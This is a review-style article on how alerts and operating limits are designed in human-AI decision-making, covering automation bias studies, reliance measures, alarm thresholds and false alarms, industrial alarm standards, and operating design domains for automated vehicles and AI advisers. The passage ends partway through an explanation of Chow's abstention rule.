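# Alerts and operating limits in human-AI decision-making: how they are designed and whether they reduce biased or poor decisions

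## Errors in human-AI decisions, and what alerts and limits are meant to do

In human-AI decision-making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors read scans and some loan officers judge applicants this way. This keeps a person responsible, and ideally the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes, but often they do not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to many studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. Designers have tried to remedy this with alerts and operating limits. An alert signals that a human or AI error is likely and needs attention. An operating limit sets the conditions under which the AI, or the person using it, may act.

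A radiologist might read chest X-rays with a program that marks suspected tumours. If the program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist therefore misses it, that is an omission error, a failure to act because the system raised no alert. If the program marks an old scar and the radiologist reports it as a tumour, that is a commission error, a wrong action taken on the system's advice. Both are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice from an AI, if the absence of a mark counts as advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as when the radiologist dismisses the program's mark on a real tumour.

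Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system too readily, even against contrary evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat the contrary evidence as part of the concept. By their definition, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but has only made an error if there was nothing else to consult. They cite a 1992 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% did so, although cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same tendency with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis,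 though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Mosier and her colleagues explained automation bias as a way to save effort, in which people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated attention as central. They brought together two mostly separate lines of research, one on automation bias in people who use decision aids and the other on complacency, in which people who supervise an automated task become worse at noticing its failures when other tasks compete for their attention. They argued that similar attentional processes lie behind both. With a long queue of films and a ringing telephone, the radiologist looks at the marks and spends less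 time on the unmarked parts of each film.

In their model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation interact over time. Bias tends to be stronger, for instance, when the aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. Both experts and novices were susceptible. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If telling people to be careful does so little, much of the remedy has to come from the design of the system and the work around it. Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people with only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms.

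Inattention does not explain every case of automation bias, so Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which the user looks at that evidence and still defers to the machine. Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice produced 33.3% more omission errors and 65.8% more commission errors than no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

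Their example of the strong form is less convincing. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. But a two-week break is meant to let the first reading fade, so the experts may have had no contrary judgement in mind when they saw the AI's figure. The experts also made no second unaided estimate, so some of the 38 reversals could be the ordinary variation of a person who estimates the same image twice. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, comes closer to the strong form. Among players who had just judged that a partner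 was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when AI advice encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

Some of this deference may be reasonable, because a person who doubts their own judgement has grounds to follow a system that is usually better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system can actually do, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with few gig workers, but still defers to its verdict on a gig worker. Their reply is convincing for that officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system, but less so where researchers diagnose bias from bad outcomes alone, because anyone who sensibly follows a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes make a mistake by doing so.

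An alert that points to unread evidence can help a person who has not looked at it, but a person who has read the evidence and still defers needs a reason to doubt the machine in that particular case, or a limit that withholds its advice. Some people follow machines for reasons that have little to do with trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

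### Three meanings of "bias"

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output. People also have biases that don't depend on a machine. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received, which can easily be an AI's estimate. Base rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. "Bias" can also mean unequal treatment of groups, by a person or by a system. If hospitals have underdiagnosed heart disease in women, a model that learns from their records may continue to miss it.

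Human and AI biases can make each other worse. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one AI model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the advice, and its skew and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A remedy for one kind of bias may not reduce the others. For example, an alert might make officials more sceptical of an AI's advice in general, but they might still doubt it more often for applicants from one group.

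### Where alerts and limits act

Alerts and limits can each address the person or the machine. In the radiologist's clinic the four combinations might look like this:

| | The person | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The radiologist marks a film as normal, and the software flags a shadow in the left lung. | A message warns that the film is blurred and the AI's reading of it is probably unreliable. |
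| Limit | The software accepts no report until the radiologist has entered a reading of their own. | The AI gives no reading for patients under 18. |

An alert leaves the decision with the person, so it can only help if the person responds. An alert system can raise an alert when there is no error (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is an error (a miss). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that flag a real error. As alerts become frequent or often false, people respond to them less, which is called alert fatigue.

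Limits define an operating envelope, the stated conditions under which a system, or a person using it, may act. Makers of automated vehicles call this an operational design domain. Users cannot override a hard limit, but they can override a soft one, which only warns or resists. An AI abstains when it withholds advice on a case, and if the case then passes to a person to decide, this is called deferral. Requiring the radiologist to enter a reading before seeing the AI's advice is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice.

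Real products combine alerts and limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a software update that Tesla issued in December 2023 as part of a recall of two million cars with its automated steering feature. The update made the visual alerts to drivers more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention to the road. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. Remedies also depend on all three. For example, someone in a clinic decides whether radiologists may switch the alerts off.

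### How researchers measure reliance

A questionnaire about trust will not show whether an alert worked, since trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measure on an older design from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system. The participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. For a yes-or-no question, four outcomes are informative:

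| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which they switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's advice when that advice is correct. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

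The table leaves out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the radiologist and the program both find a tumour and the report records it, the report doesn't show whether the radiologist relied on the program or ignored it.

The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 films out of 100. On 8 of them, the radiologist makes the same mistake before seeing the advice and sticks to it. On the other 12, the radiologist is right at first but switches to the wrong advice on 4. The final report then matches the wrong advice on 12 of the 20 films, or 60%. Of the 12 films where wrong advice could have changed a right answer, it did so on 4, or 33%. Those 4 films are 4% of the full 100. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is also a share of all AI-assisted estimates, so the rate among experts who were right and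 then saw a wrong estimate must have been higher. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 compared final answers with the advice, as in the 60% figure, and another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' measure. Rates of over-reliance from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

The four outcomes suit the kind of AI that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as typical of this research, one that predicts a single label which the user accepts or rejects. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

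weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational. In their experiment, a statistical model of the final estimates gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as the expert's own. The AI's figure got more weight under time pressure, but right-to-wrong reversals did not become more frequent. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. If the true figure in the example is 22%, the pathologist has moved from a right estimate to a wrong one, which counts as over-reliance when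 judged by the outcome, even though they used the advice reasonably.

Many studies and most workplaces do not record people's answers before they see the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance in such data by using a control group that worked without AI. The share of the control group who disagreed with the AI on a case shows how many people could have switched to its answer, and the difference between the groups' average decisions shows how much change occurred. This method gives an acceptance rate for the group but cannot identify which individuals accepted the advice. Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so experiments that do it may find less over-reliance than there would be among people who see the advice straight away.

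Most researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but nobody knows at the moment of decision which advice is right. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level an ideally rational person would choose on the same information. People may lose performance by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or by following it at about the right rate but on the wrong cases. An alert that only makes people warier will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so whether decisions improve depends on which error was doing more harm. An alert that helps people tell good advice from bad can reduce both errors. Because over-reliance can fall in either case, a study that reports only that fall doesn't show which effect the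 alert had.

### What different kinds of study can show

Researchers can use theory to work out when an alert or limit would help, but only by assuming how people respond. They can test those assumptions in controlled experiments, where they know the right answers and assign the designs at random, so they can attribute a difference in decisions to the design. These experiments often lack realism. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 simulated the AI.

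Clinical deployments involve real doctors and patients, but the correct diagnosis may emerge late or never, and other changes in the hospital can coincide with the new software. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how a warning or limit failed, but they cannot give a success rate because they don't include the crashes that warnings prevented. Usage records of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands, cover very large numbers of real approvals. They show what people clicked but seldom whether the click was right, so a high approval rate could reflect careless users or a reliable agent. Experiments on discrimination can reveal unequal treatment by presenting cases that differ only in a person's group, which ordinary case files rarely do, but participants usually know that their decisions won't affect real applicants.

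## How an alert works: thresholds, false alarms and human response

Suppose an insurance company's staff use an AI to draft answers to customers' questions, and a second program, the detector, scores each draft for how likely it is to be wrong. Some correct answers get high scores and some wrong ones get low scores, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which staff see an alert. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, sorts the results into four kinds: hits (alerts on wrong answers), false alarms (alerts on correct answers), misses (wrong answers with no alert) and correct rejections (correct answers with no alert). The theory's measures can describe a person, a machine or both together (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*).

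### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. Only a better detector can reduce misses and false alarms at once. The usual measure of a detector's quality is its sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average score of wrong answers and the average score of correct ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The hit rate is the share of errors that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that raise one. A detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers has a d′ of about 2.1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ roughly the same.

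The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and silence has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The alert is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the company should flag answers that are more likely wrong than right. But if checking an answer takes 2 minutes and correcting a wrong one takes an hour once a customer has acted on it, a false alarm wastes 2 minutes and a miss wastes 58, since catching the error would have taken 2 minutes anyway. The threshold is then 2/60, so the company should flag any answer with more than about a 3.3% chance of being wrong, including many that are almost certainly correct.

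### Why a better AI has less believable alerts

Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. The detector catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. The company then replaces the AI with one that is wrong 1% of the time, and keeps the detector and its threshold unchanged.

| | 5% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
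| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| All alerts | 135 | 107 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 7.5% |
| Errors among answers with no alert | 10 of 865 | 2 of 893 |

The share of alerts that are right, the positive predictive value, has fallen by three-quarters although the detector is no worse. There are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct answers to flag by mistake. With b for the share of answers that are wrong, the general formula is

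positive predictive value = (hit rate × b) / (hit rate × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

The fall could be steeper in practice, because as an AI improves, it may stop making the obvious errors first, leaving the ones that are harder to detect.

These alerts are still worth checking. If checking an answer always reveals any error in it, going through all 107 alerts takes about three and a half hours and catches eight wrong answers, whereas checking all 1,000 answers would take 33 hours and catch ten. But staff who find nothing wrong with twelve alerts out of thirteen may well stop checking. If they do, all ten wrong answers reach customers, the same number as with the worse AI when staff checked every alert.

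Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even if an alarm is sensitive and gives few false alerts per hour of safe driving, most of its alerts will be false because collisions are so rare. Good operators can have the same effect as a good AI. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) showed in a simulated process-control task that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so more of the warnings they get are false. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts reviewed 315 collision alerts from one West African air traffic system and judged 313 of them false. Technical problems partly caused this, so rarity does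 not always fully explain false alerts.

### How people respond

Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, for following advice of any kind. How far people should comply depends on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and how far they should rely on the system depends on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are free of errors. With the better AI, the insurance staff have little reason to believe any single alert but very good reason to relax when there is none, since 99.8% of the unflagged answers are correct.

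Researchers call alert fatigue caused by false alarms the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) is the most detailed test of it. Across four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers while they did other work. The alarm always caught 80% of the faults and wrongly flagged 40% of the good containers. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

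In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time acted on nearly all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 acted on some alarms and ignored others, which could not help because they could not tell true alarms from false ones.

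Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this experiment. The students lost the same number of points for a miss or a false alarm, so they did best to ignore any alarm that was less than 50% likely to be true. In the insurance office, where a miss costs 29 times as much as a false alarm, doing the same would be a bad mistake.

In the second experiment, students could check whether an alarm was true by opening the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of all alarms. When 90% were true, students got only 87% right, because they often acted without checking. Checking took time from their other work, though. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but when students had a third task and only 10% of alarms were true, they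 ignored most alarms, even though they could have checked them. If an office adds alerts without allowing time to check them, its staff will probably ignore many of them too.

False alarms may also weaken reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had an alarm that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. Others had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, against about 0.4 seconds with the miss-prone one. While their alarm was silent, they also steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though silence always meant there was no failure. Misses reduced reliance but not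 compliance. Dixon and Wickens had earlier seen the same pattern, less clearly, among pilots flying simulated drones. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms lower their opinion of the whole system more.

Other results don't fit this pattern. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment kept relying on the alarm's silence no matter how many alarms were false, as long as silence was usually right. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots complied less with a collision alert when it gave four false alarms for every miss than when false alarms and misses were equally common, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more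 false alarms to avoid misses. However, their false-alarm-prone alert was right 72% of the time (42 of 58 alerts) and Dixon and colleagues' was right 56% of the time, so neither experiment tests what happens when only 7.5% of alerts are right.

The best field evidence is more reassuring than the laboratory findings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on converging paths. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and ignored no more of them. They had often acted before the alert came. Because they were watching the same aircraft themselves, they could check an alert, like the students who could open the data.

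### A threshold for the person and the machine together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, dropped the cost rule's assumption that people act on every alert. They modelled the alarm and the person as two imperfect observers with partly overlapping information, in which the person investigates after an alarm and then decides. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. The analysis showed that this threshold is generally not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the person's workload.

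The insurance company's better AI shows how this can happen. If the detector's scores follow normal curves of equal width, the company could choose among these thresholds:

| Threshold | Alerts | Right alerts | Staff time saved if they check every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 107 | 8 | 4.5 hours |
| Set by the cost rule | 57 | 7 | 5 hours |
| Raised until 30% of alerts are right | 14 | 4 | 3.5 hours |

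The old threshold is now too low because a given score is less likely to indicate a real error when errors are rarer. The cost rule gives the best result in theory, but if staff check all of 14 believable alerts and only half of 57 doubtful ones, the company does better with the 14. Before choosing a threshold, it would need to know how its staff respond to alerts, which a test of the detector alone cannot show.

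The best threshold can differ between people doing the same task. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker that sometimes missed errors and sometimes flagged correct words. On the easier passages, a more sensitive setting cut the better spellers' errors by 30%. Which setting helped more depended on the combination of the person's ability and the text's difficulty. The researchers warn that the direction of the effect will vary between applications, so this result can't be used to set thresholds elsewhere without testing them on users.

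Letting users choose their own setting is not a reliable solution. Gadala and colleagues found that participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they did better with. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked 207 people how much they would pay for a warning before deciding whether to spend $5 to protect themselves against a possible $20 loss. People paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. They seemed to treat false alarms and misses as equally bad, even though a false alarm wasted $5 and a miss cost $15 more than protection would have.

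### Other design choices

A graded alert keeps more of the detector's score than a yes-or-no alert, which discards most of it. The insurance company could mark in red the 14 most suspicious answers, of which 30% would be wrong, and in yellow the next 43, of which about 6% would be wrong. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gives its clinicians red, yellow and green alerts, and researchers have tried colour-coded warnings on advice from large language models. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that people in a laboratory task trusted graded alarms more, complied with them more, and did better both at the alarm task and at their other work. The results were best when people could also check the data. But Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their collision alert. Pilots responded faster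 with it when steering was easy but slower when steering was hard, perhaps because an uncertain alert takes more thought than a definite one.

The timing of an alert involves a trade-off much like the one over the threshold. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes it for collision warnings in cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the hazard may go away by itself. The insurance company has an easier choice because a drafted answer doesn't change on its own. It can show the alert while the clerk is reading the draft, when a correction takes two minutes, rather than after the clerk has sent it.

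An alert can interrupt people or stay visible until they look. Sounds and pop-up windows are hard to overlook, but they take attention from other work even when they are false. Wickens and Colcombe saw some evidence that spoken alerts distracted pilots from steering as false alarms became more common. It would make sense for the company to interrupt its clerks only for red alerts and put an unobtrusive mark beside yellow ones.

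Giving a reason can make an alert much easier to check. A clerk who sees only "this answer may be wrong" has to reread the whole policy or rely on a general opinion of the detector. A clerk who sees "The draft gives an excess of $250, but clause 4 gives $500" can verify it in seconds. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that easier checking matters most when few alerts are true, although they tested access to data, not written reasons. A reason can also be wrong, and a clerk who accepts a plausible but mistaken one may change a correct answer to a wrong one, so the alert should point to evidence.

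Repeated alerts use up attention without adding information. If the detector flags every draft that mentions flood cover because of one badly worded clause, the company should fix the clause or group the alerts into one. In chemical plants, operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit is important. Ugarov and colleagues recount that the general safety alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was off so that false alarms would not wake people at night, which may have added to the deaths in the 2010 blowout.

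Finally, the company has to keep measuring the detector after release, because the numbers of hits and false alarms change whenever the AI, the customers or the staff change. Counting how many alerts were right is fairly easy. Misses are harder to count, because nobody checks the answers that raised no alert. With the better AI, only 2 of the 893 unflagged answers are wrong, and a random sample of 100 would contain neither of them about four times in five. The company could easily conclude from such a sample that its detector never misses an error. It would do better to plant known errors among the drafts, or to trace customers' complaints back to the original answers.

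### Checkers that share the AI's errors

The detector in an AI product is often another AI model, and sometimes it is the same model with different instructions. If both learned from the same data, they may make the same errors. Suppose that 30 of the first AI's 50 errors come from an outdated rule in both models' training data, and the other 20 are ordinary slips. The detector might catch 18 of the 20 slips but only 3 of the 30 errors caused by the rule, which is 21 of 50 in all. A developer who had tested it only on slips would expect it to catch 90% of errors, but it would catch 42%. The absence of an alert would also mislead clerks, who would naturally take agreement between two programs as confirmation.

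A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. *The effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays* supports this with an older experiment in which people watched a system for faults together with an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm had separate, partly overlapping or fully overlapping information. The more it overlapped, the worse the two together were at telling faults from normal operation. The experiment varied what people could see, not how they had learned, so it is only an analogy for AI models with common training data, but the statistical reason is the same in both cases.

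A model from another developer may help, but only to the extent that its training was different. It is safer to check against something that doesn't depend on a language model's memory, such as the text of the policy, a database or a calculation. The company should test any checker on mistakes that the AI it is meant to check has actually made.

### Alarm rationalisation in industry

Operators of refineries and power stations have had too many alarms for decades, and their industries have written standards on the problem. The best known are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a body of chemical engineers, explains how to apply them. Under both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, an alarm should indicate only a problem that requires the operator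 to act. A message that needs no action may be useful information, but it shouldn't be an alarm.

The company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets definitions, priorities and responsibilities. Engineers then identify possible alarms from hazard studies and the list of existing ones. In the next step, rationalisation, a team of specialists with a facilitator reviews the alarms against the philosophy, decides which to keep, gives each a priority and records the reason for it. Design, operation and maintenance follow, and the company monitors the results and uses them in the next review. Any later change to an alarm needs formal approval. Because a full review is expensive, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant whose alarm figures are acceptable can start with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often for no good reason.

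The standards also give numbers to aim for:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | far from this split |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Floods tend to happen when something has gone badly wrong and the operator most needs clear information. The target of one alarm in ten minutes gives the operator time to understand the problem, act and see the plant recover before the next alarm.

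If one clerk handles all 1,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, the worse AI produces about 17 alerts an hour and the better one about 13. Both exceed the manageable limit of 12 an hour in these standards, but that limit may not apply to clerks. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries should adjust them. A clerk who can settle an alert in two minutes could probably handle more alerts an hour than a refinery operator can.

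A plant could meet its alarm targets by deleting useful alarms. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* therefore also has companies assess whether each high-priority alarm helps the operator understand what is happening. The fourth edition of the British guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), likewise begins its design principles with human-centred design and the role of the operator.

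### Advice from human factors specialists

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association for people who study how humans work with technology, has made recommendations specifically for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. It recommends "salient and timely" alerts whenever a person has to step in to keep things safe or take over from the machine. This recommendation sets no limit on false alarms, so a developer could follow it fully and still produce the 107 alerts in the worked example. It needs to be used together with something like the industrial standards.

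Several of the other recommendations would make alerts easier to judge. HFES wants developers to tell users about any known limits on where a system works. It also says the system should explain its outputs and show, during use, how confident it is and how reliable its data are. For safety-critical uses, HFES asks for realistic trials in which representative users must show that they can notice the AI's failures and take control in time, even when inattentive or busy with something else. Such a trial would test the alert and the person together, as Sorkin and Woods's analysis requires. HFES recommends training too, but training did not prevent automation bias in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, so it is unlikely to make up for a badly designed alert.

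HFES recommends that a system that could cause harm go into a safe state when it fails and act more cautiously when it is uncertain. These are operating limits, which can work even if nobody notices an alert.

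## How an operating limit works: permitted conditions, withheld advice and handover

An operating limit moves a decision to another person or procedure, so it helps only if that person or procedure makes better decisions. For example, a program that does not read children's chest X-rays cannot mislead a radiologist about them, but someone still has to read them.

### Writing an operating envelope

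The car industry has the most detailed method for writing an operating envelope. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes J3016, which defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver. At level 3, it does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system needs nobody to take over but works only in certain conditions, and a level 5 system would work everywhere. J3016 calls the conditions a driving feature is designed for its operational design domain.

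The first step in setting an operating limit is to list the conditions in which the system may operate. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A parallel regulation on vehicle approvals was still pending in December 2026. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July.

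Each condition then needs a measurable bound, such as "less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour" instead of "light rain", which is too vague to test. In a draft, the European Commission (2021) suggests bounds of this kind for automated vehicles: a minimum range of vision in fog, a maximum wind speed, a maximum depth of water on the road, and upper and lower limits for brightness and temperature.

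The third step is to detect when the vehicle leaves these conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the standard ISO 34503, distinguishes the conditions the vehicle was designed for, the conditions where it will be deployed, and the conditions it is in at a given moment. Detection means comparing the current conditions with those the vehicle was designed for, which is possible only if the vehicle can measure each one. The draft also calls for tests outside the permitted conditions and states that no list will cover everything a vehicle may meet. The final standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), specifies how to classify conditions and what format to use when defining the domain. It does not cover monitoring those conditions, so a manufacturer could follow it and still produce a vehicle that fails to detect fog.

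The last step is to specify what an automated vehicle does when it reaches the limit of its defined operating conditions. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide to safety assurance, gives two options, handing control back to a human driver or bringing the vehicle to a safe state. If engineers cannot show that the vehicle is safe within those conditions, the guide advises them to consider narrower ones.

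An AI component may need more detailed operating limits than the machine it is part of. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, develop a method for defining these limits under draft guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator. Developers specify the range and distribution of each input, then use them to check that the training data represent the conditions in which the AI will operate. In a hospital, limits that permit the AI's use on patients over 90 would require enough X-rays of such patients in the training data.

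A short envelope for a program that advises on chest X-rays could look like this, with invented figures:

| Permitted condition | How the software checks it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 18 or over | Date of birth in the hospital record | No AI reading; a radiologist reads the film alone |
| Frontal view, sharpness score of at least 70 out of 100 | Measurement of each image | The radiographer repeats the film, or a radiologist reads it alone |
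| X-ray machine on the tested list | Machine code in the image file | No AI readings from that machine until it passes a test on 500 local films |
| Estimated chance of error no higher than 5% | The model's confidence score | Deferral to a radiologist |
| User is a qualified radiologist who has read fewer than 80 films that day | Login and daily count | The film goes to another radiologist |
| Error rate below 4% in the monthly audit | Two radiologists reread 200 random films | The hospital suspends the program |

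The right-hand column needs as much care as the other two. The car industry calls its version a minimal risk condition, a state such as parking on the shoulder that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises J3016 for letting what counts as minimal risk vary with the system's failures. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors and the car stops in a busy lane because it can no longer find the shoulder. The commentary would count that as a failure, even if stopping was the best the damaged system could do. Otherwise, a badly designed car that can only ever stop in its lane would always meet the standard.

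"No AI reading" can hide the same mistake. Withholding a reading is safe at noon, when a radiologist will read the film within the hour. At night, if the hospital relies on the program to pick out urgent films, it may leave a film showing a collapsed lung in the queue until morning. The envelope should therefore state who reads the film and by when.

### Limits set by the model's own uncertainty

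A film can meet every listed condition and still be hard to read. The fourth row of the sample envelope deals with this by using the model's own estimate of its chance of error. The usual way to set the cut-off is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. If p is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, answering has an expected cost of p × C(error), while deferring costs C(deferral). The AI should abstain when

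p > C(deferral) / C(error)

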